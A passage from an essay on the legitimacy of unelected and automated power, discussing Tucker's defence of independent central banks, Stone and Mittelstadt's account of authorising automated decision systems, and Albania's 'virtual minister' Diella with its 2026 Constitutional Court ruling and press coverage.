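Defenders of unelected judges point to how a US federal judge gets and keeps her office. An elected president nominates her and an elected Senate confirms her, under a constitution that the people's representatives can amend. Only Congress can remove her, by impeachment, so she can rule against the president who chose her without fearing for her job. These defenders add that the constitution itself provides for her independence from voters.

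Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worked out a similar defence for central bankers in *Unelected Power* (2018). A minister who controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them before an election and leave the inflation to his successor, so voters who want stable prices have a reason to take control of interest rates away from ministers. Tucker argues that a legislature should hand a task to an independent agency only if it can state the goal clearly enough to monitor, if the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and if politicians would struggle to keep their promises without the agency. In his view, the agency should not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gets what, and its leaders should publish how they use their discretion and answer to elected legislators in public.

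British law provides an example of such a record. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank sets interest rates, but the Treasury sets the inflation target. The Treasury can also direct the Bank in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can repeal the Act. A homeowner who asks why the Bank's committee may raise the cost of her mortgage can trace the committee's authority to people she helped to elect.

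Elected bodies gave the Bank its powers for a stated purpose and can take them back. The Warden got his from a council that he may well control, and the shopkeeper has no part in choosing its members. The Warden's defenders therefore weaken their own case when, as they sometimes do, they cite judges and central bankers as proof that nobody really objects to unelected power.

The objection to Tucker's kind of defence is that delegation can go further than anyone agreed to. Locke argued that the people give a legislature power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". A modern voter picks a party for its policies on tax or hospitals, and may never have thought about the mandate of a central bank whose founding statute passed before she was born. Agencies' powers also grow. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds, which raised the prices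 of assets owned mostly by richer people. Few legislators had debated anything like this when they made the banks independent. Tucker took such episodes seriously, and wanted legislators to set out in advance what an agency may do in an emergency.

Leaving a statute in force year after year is some evidence that legislators approve of it if they know what the agency is doing and could realistically stop it. If the agency's work is too technical for them to follow, they may just not have noticed. This is more likely when the agency uses an AI system, because the officials who use it may not understand it either. The argument that residents consent to a government by staying has the same weakness.

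### Lawful appointment to an unjust office

An office can be one that no one should hold even if every appointment to it is properly documented. Magistrates in apartheid South Africa held lawful appointments under statutes passed by a parliament that the black majority could not vote for. On the views of Rawls, Christiano and Kolodny, those appointments gave the magistrates no rightful authority over black South Africans, because the constitution itself denied them the vote.

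Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the apartheid state's police did nothing wrong in arresting murderers, because the state had an overriding reason to enforce its law against murder, but that the state was still illegitimate. Pointing to the harm a decision prevented is therefore not enough to show that the decision-maker was entitled to make it.

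Legal defects in an appointment don't always matter morally. If a clerk put the wrong date on a judge's letter of appointment, a court might find her rulings void, but few people would think the parties before her had suffered an injustice. Appointment records are evidence of whether an official was authorised, but somebody still has to judge which of the rules behind them deserve respect.

### Two mistakes about automated decisions

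Stone and Mittelstadt write mainly about automated decision systems, by which they mean any system that wholly or partly automates decisions about people, such as university admissions or pretrial detention. They define legitimacy as a relation between the people who use power through a system and the people affected by it. Power is the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect others' interests, and the firm that designs a system can have it as much as the official who uses it. They also hold that legitimacy comes before fairness, since legitimacy concerns whether somebody should have a power at all, and fairness concerns how to use it. A researcher who perfects the fairness of a detention algorithm without asking who may detain people has, in effect, assumed that the power to detain them is legitimate.

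They first object that scholars of technology often treat legitimacy as a matter of public belief. They cite a definition of an organisation's legitimacy as a judgement that its actions are desirable or appropriate by prevailing values. They concede that it is often unclear whether such writers are deliberately studying beliefs, confusing beliefs with entitlement, or claiming that legitimacy is nothing more than belief. Like Simmons, they point out that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is not reporting other people's attitudes. Beliefs can also be badly wrong, as when the public thought Enron and Volkswagen were upstanding companies before their misconduct came out.

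Some writers think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems. One reason is what they call embeddedness, meaning that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider whether it should have its power. Repeated contact makes the institution seem normal, and people start to overlook its bad conduct. Automated systems also look objective, and firms often keep the details secret.

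If Stone and Mittelstadt are right about daily use, ten years of living with Assessor, the imaginary council's housing system, have made tenants' attitudes worse evidence of its authority. That would undermine the familiar defence that those years amount to a gradual grant of authority. Complaints may fall because tenants have got used to the system or because the council has fixed its faults. Researchers could tell these apart by giving new and long-standing tenants the same description of a serious error and comparing their reactions. Habit doesn't always stop people from objecting, as the campaign against Robodebt showed.

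Stone and Mittelstadt defend measuring beliefs about legitimacy for practical reasons. A company or agency needs public support to keep operating, so evidence that people think it illegitimate can force it to change. Campaigners can also use such evidence, as opponents of sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple did. Where the public is well informed, beliefs can also be a rough guide to entitlement. Stone and Mittelstadt object only to relying on beliefs alone. They want researchers to work out the standards for legitimacy independently and then audit decision-makers against them.

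They also object to writers who ground legitimacy in fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise. They follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in separating who holds power, how they use it, and what they use it for. A defendant might ask why Magistrate Smith, rather than Joe from down the road, may set her bail. Learning that Joe would be consistent, well informed and kind doesn't answer her question. In another example, you have an excellent record as an investor and your friend wastes his money. You would manage his finances better than he does, but you still have no right to do so.

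This is close to Estlund's point about experts and bosses. Raz could accept the verdict on the friend without accepting the general rule, because he thinks that on some matters deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding well. The complaint is also slightly unfair to some of its targets, such as Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who argued that American legislators delegate power to agencies for their expertise and efficiency, and that automation undermines both grounds. If a legislature gave an agency power because of its expertise, losing that expertise bears directly on whether the grant still holds. Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this. They say that if the grant of power requires fair use, an unfair use goes beyond the grant and is illegitimate. So the quality of decisions can help to end an authorisation but can't create one.

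*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) also combines belief with authorisation. Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief that power "is being exercised in a rightful manner", and worries that without it compliance would depend on surveillance and force. He starts from Constitutional AI, the method the company Anthropic uses to train its models to follow a written list of principles. He thinks a company's list can make a system's values easier to examine, but that a private firm can't make political choices on the public's behalf. He proposes that citizens draft the principles themselves, through hearings and assemblies, and that every advanced model used in their country be required to follow them.

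Abiri's proposal relies on the idea that people should have a say, which his definition of legitimacy leaves out. If legitimacy were only belief, a good advertising campaign for Anthropic's list could do as well as an assembly, and Abiri clearly thinks it couldn't. Even if citizens wrote the list, it would govern only how Assessor decides and for what ends. The council would still need the power to let Assessor decide who lives where.

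### Consent, public reason and votes

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that not every automated system needs a new authorisation. An employer who already has a lawful power to hire people, for example, may be able to use software to do it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had argued that AI raises no new demand for legitimation, because officials mostly use it within systems that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that what matters is whether the parties or the power have changed, not whether there is coercion. When American courts began using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial, a decision that voters and legislators had given to judges. The judges' power also changed, because they could now rely on scores whose workings they could not see.

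They then test three ways of authorising such a new power, and do not expect one of them to suit every case.

Automated systems often fail to meet the usual requirement that consent be informed and voluntary. People may not know that a system is in use, and even a well-documented one may be too complex for many of them to understand. They also often have no real alternative. A defendant can't choose another court, every lender in a market may use scoring software, and the nearest school that admits pupils without an algorithm may be too far away. Since people with little money have the fewest alternatives, under a consent standard the same system would be legitimate for a rich applicant and illegitimate for a poor one. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best authorise low-stakes systems, such as ones people could easily do without.

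Reuben Binns, who works on human-centred computing at Oxford, proposed public reason for settling disputes between decision-makers and the people they affect. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that Rawls designed public reason for constitutional essentials, where he expected citizens to have enough common ground to reach answers. Choices about automated systems are much more detailed. For example, if the designers of a program that predicts reoffending reduce the number of prisoners it wrongly keeps in prison, the number it wrongly releases tends to rise, and vice versa. Reasonable people will weigh the harm of imprisonment against the risk to the public differently, and no shared principle settles the right balance. Stone and Mittelstadt see two possible exceptions. Some systems may have become part of society's basic structure, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued, and others affect a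 group with enough shared beliefs, such as a profession.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, because a vote can settle a question even when people still disagree about it. Their standard is equal influence, meaning that no one has more capacity than anyone else to affect the outcome. This is hard to meet, since representatives have more influence than the people they represent, most voters can't judge technical questions, and rich people have more time and money for politics. Stone and Mittelstadt consider these objections and remain cautiously optimistic. They argue that a vote prevents some people from deciding for everybody else, but don't claim that voters would choose fairer systems.

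In the prison example, if a software firm set the balance between wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release, nobody with a mandate chose it, even if it is sensible. An elected legislature could set the balance itself, or tell a named official to set it and publish the figure.

### Albania's virtual minister

The best-documented attempt to give a computer system high public office involves Diella, a virtual assistant that Albania's government put on its public services website, e-Albania, in January 2025. By September, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions, according to government figures reported in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Prime Minister Edi Rama, whose Socialist Party had won its fourth election in a row that May, then gave Diella a place in his new cabinet.

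Presidential decree 331, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama prime minister, and decree 333, of 15 September, appointed the rest of the Council of Ministers. Both made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual minister of artificial intelligence named Diella. Before parliament held its confidence vote, Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the opposition was calling this unconstitutional.

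The government's records differed on what the decrees had created. The Albanian Government's account of the swearing-in lists Rama and sixteen ministers, and describes the ministers taking an oath with a hand on the Constitution. It mentions Diella only in Rama's entry, as a virtual "Ministry" for which he takes responsibility. The Council of Ministers' web page, however, called Diella a Minister of State.

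Diella was to work on public procurement. Officials can rig a tender by writing its terms to suit a favoured company. The Albanian government, led by Rama, gave the example of a tunnel contract that required bidders to have experience with musical systems. It said that Diella would make such favouritism impossible and that companies' documents would be public. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free of corruption", the Austrian news outlet Kosmo reported.

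Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities with no basis in the Constitution or in statute. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports their view that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank. They also said that only a real person can hold government office, because an algorithm can't answer to citizens for what it does. The court agreed in November 2025 to hear the case in plenary session, and heard it on 26 May 2026.

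The director of AKSHI, the national information agency that runs Diella and reports directly to the prime minister, had been placed under house arrest in December along with her deputy. Prosecutors accuse them of steering contracts to companies close to them and of intimidating competitors. Rama saw no need to act and answered that the agency had saved citizens more than €600 million. The accusations are unproven, but the case shows why a record that names only the software is not enough. Anyone who wanted to rig a tender that Diella screened would try to influence the people who maintain the system.

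On 8 October 2026 a majority of the court rejected the deputies' request. The announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed, dealt with three possible grounds for hearing the case:

- The court can review general legal rules, but the contested passages affected one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions, but this group of deputies was neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.
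- It can check whether the holders of constitutional offices are eligible for them, but whatever words the decrees used, Diella was not such an office-holder.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court described Diella as an AI platform that officials use to process procurement data faster, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. The court also reasoned that Diella is not a ministry, because a ministry has its own organisation and assets and answers for its acts, and Diella has none of these features (passages printed in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

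The judges also stated general principles about AI in government. Public powers come from the Constitution and the law, and using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace them. If an AI system's results could affect people's rights, its use needs a clear legal framework and human oversight, and officials must be able to suspend it if somebody may have tampered with the data. Responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power, and nobody may use the technology as an excuse.

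One judge agreed with the result but argued in a concurring opinion that the case should have ended once the court found that the passages set no general rule. The deputies had not asked the court to settle a dispute over powers or to check anyone's eligibility, so he thought the majority should not have ruled on those points. He feared that doing so might stop someone else from raising them later.

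Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the court should have decided the substance of the case. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a choice of image because it conflicted with the law on how government is organised. They would have struck the passages down.

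The court rejected the case because the deputies were not the right party to bring it, and it said expressly that there was no place for examining the merits of their claims. It therefore did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional. Its reasoning seems to allow an institution whose own powers the decrees had affected to bring the dispute, although the concurring judge's worry applies here.

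The deputies had argued that Diella couldn't be a minister, and the majority held that it wasn't one. But the court left in place the passages that the deputies had wanted removed. The title also stayed in public use, so a poll could find that Albanians widely accept Minister Diella's right to screen tenders even though, on the court's reading, the office does not exist.

No court can suspend Diella from office in the way that it can suspend a human minister. In November 2025 a special anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, from her duties. Rama challenged the suspension before the Constitutional Court, which split four to four in February 2026. NOA's *Zbardhet arsyetimi i Gjykatës Kushtetuese* (2026) explains that because of the tie, his challenge failed and the suspension took effect again. The judges did agree unanimously that ministers are subject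 to the law and can be held responsible for breaking it. In Diella's case, a judge could presumably act against the official responsible for the system, so it is important that there is such an official and that people know who it is.

### How outlets reported the ruling

A reader's understanding of the court's decision depended a good deal on the outlet. TV Klan (2026) reported that Diella's appointment and functioning remained in force after the request was rejected, but did not mention jurisdiction. That was true of the decrees, but a viewer could easily have taken it as approval. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) also reported that the decrees remained in force, but explained why the court had not reviewed them.

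The headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) added that no new ministry had been created, which sounds more like a defeat for the government. Klan Kosova's title, *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së*, included both outcomes, that the court does not recognise "minister" Diella but rejects the request. 24 Ore's headline was the most favourable to the government, stating that the prime minister had the power to create the platform. The article below it doesn't support this, since it reports that the judges found the decrees were not a sufficient legal basis for creating powers or structures.

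The Bosnian broadcaster ATV reported most explicitly that the decision had not confirmed the constitutionality of the appointment, and that the court had rejected the request because of the limits of its jurisdiction. Most of these reports were accurate in what they covered. But someone who cited "the court upheld Diella" as evidence of authorisation would be citing a ruling that the court had declined to make.

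### Records that would show who authorised an AI system

To find out whether anyone authorised Assessor's decisions about the council's flats, and who, an investigator would need to see:

- The statute that gives the council power over public housing, along with evidence of who could vote for the legislature that passed it.
- The council's resolution on Assessor, with the minutes. Councillors may have thought that they were buying a system to advise housing officers, and they may have had no legal power to hand the decision to anyone else.
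- The contract with the supplier and a log of every later change. If an engineer chose how heavily to count rent arrears, she made housing policy, and somebody with a mandate needs to have approved it.
- The name of the officer who answers for each kind of decision, with figures on how many she examined and how many she changed. An officer who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so her signature would show very little.
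- The letters that tenants received. These would show whether the council told them that a computer had decided, and whether they could ask for a person instead without losing their place in the queue.
- The appeals, including who heard them and whether the council corrected similar cases afterwards. In the Robodebt scheme, officials neither appealed against adverse rulings nor followed them.
- The rules for suspending or replacing Assessor, any date on which its mandate expires, and the occasions on which somebody has used those rules.
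- Court rulings on the system, including the part that shows whether the judges decided the merits.

The published decrees make the prime minister responsible for Diella, and the court's ruling puts responsibility for each decision on the official with the legal power to make it. These records don't show what happens in actual tenders. If Diella marks a bidder's terms as suspicious and the contracting officer always follows the mark, the officer has the legal power to decide, but the people who set up the marking have a good deal of that power in practice. The files of individual tenders would show how often officers disagreed with Diella and what happened when they did.
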